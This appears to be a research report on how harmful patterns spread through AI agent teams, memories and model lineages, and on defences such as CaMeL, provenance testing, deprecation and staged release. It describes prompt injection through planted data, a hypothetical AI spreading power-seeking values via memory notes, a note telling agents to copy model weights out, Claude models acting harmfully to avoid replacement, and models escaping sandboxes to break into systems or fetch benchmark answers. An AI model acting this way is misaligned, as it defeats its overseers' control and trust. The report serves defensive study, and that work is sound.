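Language models read instructions and data as one stream of text, so a sentence in a web page can work like a request from the user. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025 to keep the two apart. It works in three steps:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program that sets out which tools to use and in what order. It never sees the web pages, emails or files involved.
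2. A quarantined model reads that material and extracts what the program asks for, such as a date or a summary. It can't use any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from, and checks the operator's security rules before each use of a tool.

If a web page contains an instruction to email a stranger, CaMeL's quarantined model may read it, but the program has no step for sending that email. Unlike a filter, CaMeL doesn't have to recognise an attack, so rewording the attack makes no difference. It stopped nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark.

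CaMeL's protection can fail when agents work in teams. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) set up three agents that each used CaMeL. One fetched records from a database, a coordinator summarised them, and a third sent out the summary. The coordinator put the summary inside its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. An instruction planted in the database therefore reached the third agent's privileged model and changed its program. The researchers fixed this with multi-CaMeL, in which agents send instructions and data separately and the interpreter blocks tool output from entering the instructions.

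In tests of five models on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Without a defence, results varied widely by model, with 36.1% of attacks succeeding against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5. The attacks came from a fixed set, so attackers who adapt to a model might succeed more often.

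CaMeL reduces usefulness more than most filters do, but the loss shrinks as models improve. On a separate set of industrial tasks, CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Success rates fall partly because the privileged model has to plan without seeing any results.

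CaMeL limits what text can make an agent do, but doesn't remove the text. If a user asks an agent to forward a document, the agent forwards any harmful passage in it too, and the next reader may have no such protection. False statements can still mislead the quarantined model. If the software loads notes from an agent's long-term memory as part of the agent's instructions, CaMeL doesn't guard against them. If it treats the notes as untrusted data, the agent can look up facts in them but can't easily follow the lessons it has learned. Das and colleagues expect that distrusting everything agents write would make the agents much less useful.

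### Limits on what an agent may write or send

Where an agent saves a text can matter as much as what the text says. Some agent programs, including the popular OpenClaw, keep a file describing the agent's character and aims, which the agent can edit and the software adds to its instructions in every session. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a carrier passed a text on in 55% of meetings when it had saved the text in that file. When the text was in another file, the carrier passed it on in 17% of meetings, mostly because it never brought the text up. At 55%, a carrier needs to meet only two new agents to produce more than one new carrier on average, while at 17% it needs to meet six. Stopping agents from editing the file could therefore keep a text's reproduction number below 1 in a network where each carrier meets few new agents.

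Limiting which agents can message each other also helps. In a team of six coding agents, texts spread much less when the first agent carrying them could message only one other agent, although the researchers had developed those texts for a team in which it could message all the others.

Das and colleagues removed the memory tool but let files persist between sessions. The first agents wrote the bad goal to a file in 74% of sessions, but the second agent acted on it in only 11% of runs, compared with 71% when it had memory, mainly because it had to find and open the file. The researchers had chosen the first agents' instructions for the version with memory, so 11% may be too low for agents that are used to working with files. An operator who removes memory also loses whatever the agent would have learned from earlier sessions.

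A less drastic approach sets different limits for different kinds of storage. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes a system that protects an agent's core settings from changes, checks ordinary files when the agent reads them back, and requires notes to pass a structured check before they become lasting memories. The system also removes some of the agent's permissions when it has just read outside material.

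### The spread of misaligned values through memory

The most worrying version of this problem can arise without an attacker. Redwood Research's 2025 essay *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes a hypothetical AI that sometimes notices it dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does nothing important about this, but occasionally it writes a striking note in its long-term memory to make later instances care more, and those instances write further notes. The initially rare disposition becomes common, and might eventually be strong enough to motivate the AI to take power from the developer. Values about long-term influence are especially likely to spread this way because they give an instance a reason to influence its successors.

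Audits before release can miss this because the model hardly ever misbehaves at that stage. Auditors could fill a memory with invented notes, but they couldn't easily reproduce months of instances choosing what to keep and what to add. Redwood Research suggests several countermeasures, most of which have drawbacks:

- Keep memories in readable text so that people can inspect them. Other formats may work better, and a model could hide a message in ordinary-looking text.
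- Divide memory into several independent stores, so that a bad note reaches only some instances.
- Run some instances without memory. One of these can monitor the others without having read their notes, though it may lack the context to recognise a bad action.
- Delete memories periodically.
- Repeat the audits while the model is in use. This takes a lot of work, and the audit team may have moved on to the next model.
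- Ask the model to look for signs of spread. It was mostly well behaved to begin with, so it may well help, unless it has read the notes and come to agree with them.

Redwood Research thinks help from the model itself, repeated audits and a monitor without memory could remove much of the risk using few resources. It also called the risk speculative because nobody had yet seen a clear example.

In discussion of the essay, a critic argued that selection among written memories is likely to be weaker and more benign than selection in training. Memories go through fewer rounds of selection than weights do in reinforcement learning, and the model's fixed weights limit what a note can make it do. The critic concluded that if training hasn't produced a power-seeking model, memory probably won't either, and that developers should expect sloppy work and cheating to spread first. The essay's author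 replied that long-term goals come more naturally to a model in use, because its work still matters after the session ends. The critic conceded that the argument is weaker if developers work hard to suppress such goals in training but ignore them afterwards, or if memories stop being text.

Later experiments support parts of both positions. Das and colleagues ran up to 100 unrelated sessions between the session where an agent wrote a note and the one where an agent could act on it. In five of the eight tests where memory grew substantially, the note remained almost fully effective throughout. The three notes that lost their effect had the most harmful goals. One was an instruction to copy the model's weights to an outside server, and a later agent added a warning that it was malicious. This fits the critic's view that extreme goals don't survive easily in text. But agents in this test could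 add notes and not delete them, which helped the notes last. The harmful goals also came from the researchers' instructions, so the experiment can't show how often a normal model would write the first note.

Memories can also get worse without any bad goal. According to *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), a system that repeatedly summarises its notes can turn a mild preference into a strong one. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave eight models notes about users' ordinary traits, such as being careful with money. The notes distorted all eight models' actions in cases where they didn't apply, and neither warnings nor relevance filters fully solved the problem. An auditor looking for malice would find nothing wrong with such notes. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *ConMem*, therefore propose judging a memory by its effect on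 behaviour. Their method compares an agent's behaviour in invented situations, including some where the memory should make no difference and some where a mistake would be risky.

### Selection among users' instructions

Weak selection can still produce a bad outcome if it continues for long enough. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who each chose one of three AI models and told it to act either for the group or for themselves. The models wrote strategies for three games in which selfish choices benefit the individual and hurt everyone else. One game doubles the players' total contributions and divides the result equally among them. A player who contributes 1 gets back 0.5 from that contribution in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64.

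After each set of games, every user compared results with another user picked at random, and copied that user's model and instruction with probability

1 / (1 + exp(own score − other's score)),

where scores run from 0 to 1. The chance of copying is 50% when the scores are equal and 73% when the other user did as much better as possible. Selection was therefore fairly gentle. The table gives the average position at the end of 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare is 0% at the worst possible total score and 100% at the best.

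| Game | Group size | Users with selfish instructions | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a shared fund | 4 | 60% | 65% |
| | 64 | 89% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 4 | 82% | 57% |
| | 64 | 91% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 4 | 44% | 91% |
| | 64 | 81% | 15% |

In large simulated groups, selfish instructions took over in every game and nearly everyone ended up worse off. Willis and colleagues stress that the simulation shows where selection leads but not how quickly. It also leaves out real users' habits, loyalties and obstacles to switching.

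Filters would be no use against an instruction to look after the user's own interests, because the instruction isn't suspicious. It spreads because it benefits the people who use it, so the remedy has to change their incentives. Willis and colleagues suggest reputation systems, ways for agents to communicate, and limits on what agents can do.

### One harmful note followed through the defences

The wiki note shows how differently these defences work. In Das and colleagues' scenario, the note leads to a deletion but contains no instruction to copy the note. Suppose it also included an instruction for agents to add the same advice to the memory of every other project they work on. The deletion would then be the note's expression, and the copying would be its transmission. The outcomes below are inferences from how each defence works.

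| Defence | Does the wiki survive? | Does the note stop spreading? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-phrase filter | No, because the note reads like ordinary security advice | No |
| Model that audits notes before storage | Only if it rejects the note | Only if it also rejects the reworded copies |
| CaMeL, with memory treated as data | Yes, because a plan for saving code has no step for deleting folders | Mostly, though an agent may copy the note when someone asks it to transfer or summarise notes |
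| No permission to delete folders | Yes | No |
| No permission to write to other projects' memory | No | Yes, unless agents use shared files |
| No memory tool | Usually, because the next agent has to find the note in a file | Partly |
| Periodic deletion of memory | Only if the deletion comes before a session with permission to delete folders | Only if it covers every project at once |
| Monitor without memory | Probably, because it sees an agent deleting the only copy and hasn't read the argument for doing so | Only if it also checks what agents write to memory |
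| Testing what the note does | Yes, if a test includes the power to delete folders | Yes, if the operator then removes every copy |

An agent that saves code rarely needs to delete folders or write to other projects' memory, so an operator could block both actions without hindering its work much.

The effect of periodic deletion depends on when each memory store is cleared. If the operator clears one project's memory each night, an agent that still has an influence-seeking note from another project can put it back the next morning. Clearing all the stores together avoids this, but it also erases everything useful the agents have learned. If the developer has already trained a new model on records of these sessions, clearing the stores won't remove what that model learned from the note.

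## Deprecation, provenance tracking and release controls as remedies for lineages

Deleting an agent's notes comes too late if a developer has already trained the next model on them. The pattern has entered a lineage, and stopping it means controlling which models have descendants and what those descendants learn from. Developers can retire a model (deprecation), trace the models and data it came from (provenance tracking), or restrict who can run it and when (release controls). Researchers have measured how traits pass between models, mostly using harmless traits such as a fondness for wolves. There is much less evidence on whether these remedies reduce the number of models that carry a trait, so most claims below about spread are inferences.

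### Routes of inheritance

Patterns spread most directly through copied weights. Somebody downloads a model, fine-tunes it and publishes the result, and other people do the same with that one. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied these family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. One tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 147 members over five generations. Granite 3.1 had 18 direct offspring. Five were fine-tuned versions, and the rest were quantizations, which store the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had offspring. A pattern in IBM's original could therefore have reached 146 other models, while one that first arose in a quantized copy would probably have gone no further.

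Laufer and colleagues also compared the models' public descriptions, which list details such as licence, language and task. Members of a family resembled each other more than random pairs did, but two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more alike than either was to the parent. Random copying errors would produce the opposite result, so developers are probably changing their versions in similar ways, such as by making them English-only. If behaviour follows the same pattern, sibling models could share an unwanted behaviour that their parent never had, and withdrawing the parent would not remove it.

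Distillation is another route, and it can connect models from different companies. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) notes that DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on reasoning text from its R1 model. Those students got their starting weights from Alibaba or Meta and much of their later behaviour from DeepSeek. A student may even learn some of the teacher's training data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that teachers can sometimes reproduce this data. Distillation doesn't require the consent of the teacher's owner. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable.

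Text can also link models when nobody means to copy anything. A developer may reuse old chat logs, or collect web pages that an earlier model wrote. The assistants that falsely claimed to be ChatGPT probably picked up the claim this way, and OpenAI's models inherited goblin language from earlier ones (see the next section). Later models also learn how an AI is supposed to behave from news stories and forum posts about earlier models.

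### Subliminal learning

If traits passed only through text that displayed them, developers could filter that text out. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that this isn't always enough, and *Nature* published their work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They called the effect subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the basic experiment:

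1. They gave a model an instruction saying, for example, that it loved owls. This was the teacher.
2. They had the teacher continue 30,000 lists of random numbers.
3. They discarded every answer that wasn't a correctly formatted list, and kept 10,000 of the others.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on those lists, without the instruction about owls. This was the student.
5. They fine-tuned another copy on lists from a model that had no such instruction, as a control.
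6. They asked both copies to name their favourite animal.

The students tended to pick up their teachers' preferences, and the effect was stronger for politicians than for animals. When the teacher's instruction was about Donald Trump, a student based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control. Preferences also transferred through continuations of chess openings, though less well than through number lists. Google's Gemma showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Mistral's Ministral showed almost none, and nobody has explained why. For some animals, the Qwen student became less likely to name the teacher's favourite.

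Filtering the numbers more carefully would probably not have helped. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from the control's, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. A better classifier might find a difference, but there was no obvious sign such as one number appearing unusually often.

The usual explanation is that teacher and student start from the same weights. The teacher's preference for owls slightly changes how it computes everything, including number lists. For a student with the same starting weights, the easiest way to match those lists may be to change in the same direction, and so acquire the same preference. A model with different starting weights would need different changes to match the same lists. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) examines this in a tiny network that reads handwritten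 digits. The student was trained only to match three extra outputs of its teacher on random noise, and its digit outputs got no training. The paper attributes the transfer of digit-reading ability to the shared starting weights, which give the two networks a common internal coordinate system.

A serious challenge comes from Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a cheap method of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a grid of weights W₀, the new weights are

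W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where A and B are two narrow grids of numbers, α sets the size of the change, and r, the rank, limits how complicated the change can be. For a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a rank of 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

Nief and colleagues found that transfer rose and then fell as they increased the LoRA rank. Before fine-tuning, Qwen named the wolf as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time. After training on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model, it did so 1.0% of the time at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. It also mostly disappeared when they removed the standard instruction telling the model that it was Qwen, with the model never naming the wolf more than 13.1% of the time.

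van der Weijden and colleagues also used LoRA, at rank 8, so their results don't answer this challenge. Cloud and colleagues got reliable transfer in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works. Subliminal learning may therefore be a minor problem for large companies that train all of a model's weights. It matters more for families of open models, where people often use LoRA and many models have the same base. The sensitivity to instructions is also a problem for testers, because a student could seem free of the trait under one instruction and show it under another.

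Different traits also pass at different rates. In *Selective Transfer*, researchers trained teachers on the questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Every student's score improved, even when the student saw only the teacher's number sequences. A planted backdoor, in which a trigger makes the model refuse to answer, passed only weakly through text, but much more strongly when students learned to match the teacher's exact probabilities for each next word. A rival that copies a model through its public interface often gets only the text, so backdoors of this kind may be hard to pass on that way. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports that hidden traits can come through more clearly with more generated data.

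Two data files could therefore look the same and pass the same filter, but only one would change the student. To tell which one, a developer would need to know which model wrote each file and whether that model shares the student's starting weights. To avoid this hidden transfer, developers can generate their data with an unrelated model. Pretraining a new model from scratch should also mostly prevent it, although the new model can still pick up habits that are readable in the text.

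If the data are already in use, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, offer a way to look for the trait inside the student. A teacher's hidden trait affects all the data it generates, while the skills in those data vary from one dataset to the next. The researchers compare the weight changes that several datasets cause and isolate the part they share. They can then amplify that part to see what the trait is, or remove it. This worked for the animal preferences with almost no loss of performance on the task, and they didn't have to know the trait beforehand. Influence-seeking would be a much harder test because a model can express it in many ways.

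### Retiring a model

"Retirement" can mean several things. Hong's *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them* reports that in May 2026 Anthropic was due to remove Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its own chat app but keep it in its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses a model. Withdrawing a model from the API is a bigger step. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice for most models, with exceptions when safety requires a faster exit. The original GPT-5 is due to be shut down on December 11, 2026, six months after the announcement. Even then, some customers may be able to pay for dedicated access, and deleting the weights is a separate decision.

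| Step | What it ends | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from a product | New conversations in the company's own app | Use through the API, including in other companies' apps |
| Withdrawal from an API | Nearly all outside use | The company's saved weights, any private access, text the model has already written |
| Deletion of weights | Any later use by the company | Published or stolen copies, successors, text the model has already written |

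None of these steps changes a successor that has already inherited the pattern. In its deprecation notices, OpenAI recommends a replacement for nearly every model it retires. If the replacement learned the pattern from the old model's outputs, users move to another model that has it. Retirement works best before the company has trained another model on those outputs.

Deprecation can remove a whole branch of a model family at once, provided the company hosts that branch. When OpenAI shuts down a base model, it also disables the versions that customers have fine-tuned from it. OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning, which stopped accepting new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from existing ones after January 6, 2027. The experimenters who copied an "awakened" persona into GPT-4o depended on fine-tuning, so outsiders are losing that way of making new models that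 carry such personas.

In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly. According to the wording quoted in Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation*, the promise also covers models in significant internal use and lasts at least as long as the company does. Anthropic will also write a report on each model it retires, including an interview with the model.

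Safety is one reason for Anthropic's commitments on model deprecation. In some tests, Claude models that faced replacement and had no other recourse took harmful actions to avoid it. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also lists the loss to users who value a particular model, the limits on research, and possible harm to the models themselves. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process.

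Keeping a retired model's weights does little to spread a pattern, because a model that nobody runs generates no text and trains no student models. The main risk is theft, which becomes more likely the longer a company keeps the weights and the more people have access to them. The company could also spread the pattern by publishing the model's writing. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reported that Opus 3 got a blog after its retirement, and later models could learn from its posts unless developers exclude them from their training data.

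### Testing for descent and labelling data

Provenance tracking helps people identify which models to withdraw and which data to leave out, but it doesn't stop any copying by itself. The records they would need are often missing. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found that over 60% of models on Hugging Face had no information about their ancestry. Laufer and colleagues found that when a parent model and its child both have a description page, the child's is about half as long on average. About 15% of children also have a different licence from their parent, and many of the changes drop restrictions that the parent's licence imposed. People would probably also drop a licence requirement to name a model's ancestors.

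Investigators can instead test for descent. The method in Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, needs only the ability to send a model questions. They give the suspected child g and the suspected parent f the same T short random prompts, avoiding ones like "To be or not to", which almost any model would complete the same way. They then compute

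μ = (number of prompts where f and g give the same next token) / T.

Unrelated models often agree, so a high μ alone is weak evidence that g descends from f. The test therefore also measures how often g agrees with control models known not to be its ancestors, and checks whether f agrees with g significantly more than every control does.

Suppose that g agrees with f on 610 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest of ten controls on 480. A gap that large would almost never arise by chance. But a false alarm is more likely across ten comparisons than in one, so the method uses stricter thresholds to keep the overall risk of a false alarm from chance at 5%. The smallest p-value (the probability of so large a gap if there were no real difference) must be at most 0.05/10, the next smallest at most 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest.

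Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. Of the pairs it identified as parent and child, 90–95% were correct, and it found 80–90% of the true pairs. It can miss a child that has been very heavily fine-tuned, and it can wrongly identify two independent medical models as related because they were trained on similar data. The 90–95% figure also depends on the mix of models. Most models in the larger collection were derived from others, and where true descendants are rare, a larger share of the identified pairs would be wrong. The largest models tested had 4 billion weights, a small fraction of the size of today's leading models. The researchers did not test the method against anyone trying to hide a model's origins.

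Distillation needs a different test, because the student may have started from unrelated weights. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) describes a test that checks the student's answers for a teacher's characteristic sentence patterns. Students trained on three different sources reproduced their own teacher's patterns more than those of the other teachers, even after the researchers removed obvious formatting marks. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes a way to infer the whole family tree of a set of related models. The method assumes that every generation is present, which is false when intermediate versions are private, and that each model has one parent, which is false when models are merged from several.

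Labels on data are simpler, if people attach them early enough. A developer can record which model wrote each file when the file is created. If that model later shows unwanted behavior, the developer can find every dataset that includes its outputs and every model trained on them. For text on the public web, authors can add a canary string, a long random code that developers search for to exclude the document from training. If a finished model can complete the code, it was probably trained on a marked document. But the code only works for documents that still contain it, and someone who quotes a marked transcript in a blog post will usually leave it out. Developers who want the text can also ignore the code.

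### Staged access and published weights

A company has the most control over a pattern before many people can use the model. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review of its behaviour and safeguards before moving to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the policy.

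- During research, the model runs in an isolated environment without internet access, because OpenAI doesn't yet trust its alignment.
- Staff then use it for real work, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. The tests before this step include replaying records of earlier coding work to see how the model behaves.
- The public gets access after further tests, including tests by outsiders for the most capable models. OpenAI offers some abilities only to people it has vetted, such as security specialists and life scientists.

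Each release stage gives a pattern new ways to spread. An isolated model can write very little that anyone else will read. A model used by staff can leave text throughout the company's systems, and a public model's outputs can spread across the web, where rivals can use them to train their own models. A review before each stage can therefore catch a pattern while it is still fairly easy to stop.

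But isolation can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around their restrictions during a security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Agents that were supposed to be separate also left each other messages in an internal service for software packages. Text could have spread between those agents before any release review.

A model can also have descendants without being released, if its developer uses it to write training data for the next one. To catch this, a company would have to review the inputs to training as well as the resulting model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes some way towards this by calling for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Adding a list of the models that wrote the training data would be useful, since a trait learned subliminally might not show up in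 behavioural tests.

Staged access ends when a company publishes the weights. Anyone can then save the file, run it offline, fine-tune it and pass it on, and the company can't switch off copies on other people's computers. Taking down the original page would not affect the 146 derivatives of IBM's model. The UK's AI Security Institute, quoted in The Decoder, says the hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

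Developers therefore have to control a model's contents before they publish it. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced on October 23, 2026. *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (InternetUA, 2026) reported that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks because it did not want to publish weights that went beyond what open models could already do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%.

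By that standard Moonshot met its aim, since a stronger open model was already available. But K3.1 Pro's predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored only 33.3%, so the filtered model kept about five-sixths of the improvement. General programming skill probably accounts for much of that gain. Moonshot was also filtering out a skill, and dispositions are harder to filter for. In August, Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Its weights were already public, so whatever tendency led it to do that is now in copies that Moonshot can't retrain.

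Moonshot first offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API, and planned to publish the weights by November 4. Until it published them, it could withdraw the model. A longer interval between the two releases would give outsiders more time to find a bad disposition while the company could still act on it, though it would also delay people who want to run or study the model themselves.

### Resistance to retirement and lost evidence

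Anthropic's safety reason for preserving weights is that some models may behave badly when they expect to be replaced. If so, frequent retirement gives them more occasions to do it, which is an objection to using retirement as a remedy. The evidence comes from tests that left the models no other recourse, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. Preserving the weights might reassure a model that cares about its weights continuing to exist, but it would do less for one that wants to stay in use, or one that identifies with its persona and tries to get its conversations into the next model's training data.

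Attached users may be a more immediate source of resistance, as they were when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. Anthropic kept Opus 3 available after retiring it. According to The Decoder, this was partly because the model was popular, and Anthropic has made no similar promise for later models. This one exception seems harmless, but a general policy of keeping well-loved models would favour any habit that makes users attached, whether or not a model intends it. Companies could weaken this effect by setting retirement dates in advance and sticking to them.

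Researchers are already losing evidence. van der Weijden and colleagues couldn't repeat Cloud and colleagues' main experiments because they could no longer fine-tune the OpenAI models involved. Experiments on those models could best show whether subliminal learning depends on LoRA, and so whether large companies need to worry about it. Saved weights don't help outside researchers who can't use them. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi praised Anthropic's promise but argued that companies still need a practical way to keep some access to old models.

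The two aims conflict less than they appear to. Most of a retired model's influence on later models comes from its widespread public use. A few vetted researchers running it in isolation would add very little if they label its outputs and keep them out of training data. OpenAI already vets users for some of its newest models and could do the same for its oldest models.

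## Two cases in which remedies were tried at several levels

OpenAI has dealt with two patterns that reached more than one level. Its models developed a habit of comparing things to goblins, and GPT-4o took on mystical characters, the Spiral personas, which encouraged users to create more of them. The company tried several remedies in each case, so the cases give some idea of how remedies combine outside the laboratory. The goblin habit was harmless and wasn't influence-seeking, since it became common through a mistake in scoring and did nothing to get the models used more. But its causes are much better documented than those of the Spiral personas, because OpenAI could inspect its own rewards and training data.

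### How a reward for one personality spread goblins

ChatGPT's users could choose among several personalities. For one of them, Nerdy, OpenAI instructed the model to be a playful and wise mentor, and also used a reward in reinforcement learning to encourage the style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of using metaphors about creatures to that reward, which gave them especially high scores, but doesn't explain why the reward favoured them.

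The first clear sign came in November 2025, when OpenAI checked the new GPT-5.1 for verbal tics after users complained that it was oddly familiar with them. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins asked to include the word "goblin" in the check. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" had risen by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

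The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4. A second investigation found that the Nerdy style accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Those figures imply that the average Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average response in other styles.

To find the cause, the investigators took answers the model had produced during reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. The Nerdy reward tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

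This explained the goblins in Nerdy conversations but not the ones elsewhere, because OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present. The investigators therefore tracked how often the words appeared over the course of training in answers with and without the instruction. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both, though they started from a much lower level in answers without it.

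The habit could then spread to later models through their training data. A model fine-tuned on model-written answers that often mention goblins uses the word more readily, and its own answers may go into the next set of examples. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

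Some links in this chain have better evidence than others. OpenAI measured the reward's bias and watched the habit spread to ordinary answers during training. It also found the words in GPT-5.5's data, but it didn't report training a version of GPT-5.5 without those examples. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the faulty reward may have produced the habit again in that model. The published figures aren't enough to tell whether the habit came from the data or the reward.

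Researchers could separate them in a small experiment. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a suitable dataset, in which a small Qwen model answered 10,000 ordinary requests under an instruction to be a nerdy mentor and always include a goblin. Researchers could train one copy of a model on those answers and another on goblin-free answers to the same requests, without using reward in either case.

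### What OpenAI did about the goblins

OpenAI responded in four ways:

| Response | What it acted on | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026 | The prompt level, by withdrawing the instruction that drew out most of the goblins | Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Removing the reward that favoured creatures | The weights level, by changing what training produces | GPT-5.5 had already started training |
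| Filtering creature words out of training data | The crossing from model outputs into new weights, and so the lineage | GPT-5.5 had already started training |
| Instructing GPT-5.5 not to mention creatures in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool | Expression in one product | The habit remained in the weights |

The Nerdy personality accounted for about two-thirds of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins, so retiring it should have removed about that share at once. But the tendency to mention them was already in the weights and in the data for the next model. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had.

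The Codex instruction was a stopgap. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes its wording, which listed six creatures and allowed animals only when they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. OpenAI also published a command for users who wanted the goblins back. It copies the instructions, deletes every line containing the word "goblins", and starts Codex with the rest.

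Other places where people used the model had no such instruction. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes Arena, a site where the public compares models, which had seen the rise in its own traffic and said it gave GPT-5.5 no instruction about gremlins. *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (TidBITS, 2026) describes a long conversation in May about a presentation, in which ChatGPT produced goblins. One conversation can't show how common the habit still was, but we would expect goblins in ChatGPT if the fixes to training had come too late for the current model.

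Simple tests could easily have missed the problem. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of putting short questions to five GPT models, ten times each. GPT-5.5 said "giraffe" every time it was asked for a creature beginning with G, and it never mentioned goblins when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The paper took this as evidence against a training artefact, but OpenAI's explanation soon pointed to training. The model tended to use goblins as metaphors while explaining something else, and the questions gave it little to explain.

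The same tests suggest that a long set of instructions can change more than its writers intend. When asked whether goblins were good or bad, GPT-5.5 answered "bad" all ten times without instructions and "good" all ten times with the Codex instructions. Those instructions cover much besides creatures, so the line about goblins may not have caused the change.

Removing the reward and filtering the data are the best matched of the four remedies, because they act on how new weights acquire the habit. They also have the least evidence: their effect should appear in models that OpenAI trained entirely after the discovery, but there seem to be no published goblin counts for those models. Even if the counts fell, they wouldn't show which remedy had worked, because OpenAI made both changes.

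### What Lopez found in public accounts

The Spiral personas were harder to study because the evidence was in other people's conversations. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes reading hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. Lopez recorded the cases by hand, without AI assistance, in case a model sabotaged the work. She found few full transcripts, so her evidence consists mainly of what people chose to post and leaves out anyone who had a similar conversation and told nobody.

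In a typical case, a user announced that their ChatGPT had "awakened", or that a being had emerged in it. The user then introduced the persona on Reddit with a long manifesto in the persona's own words. The user posted less and less about their earlier interests, and before long the AI was writing most of what the account posted. The personas wrote about spirals, recursion and their own self-awareness, and often signed off with alchemical symbols. Heavy cannabis or psychedelic use, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism seemed to make a case more likely. Lopez was surprised that romantic role-play did not seem to have the same effect.

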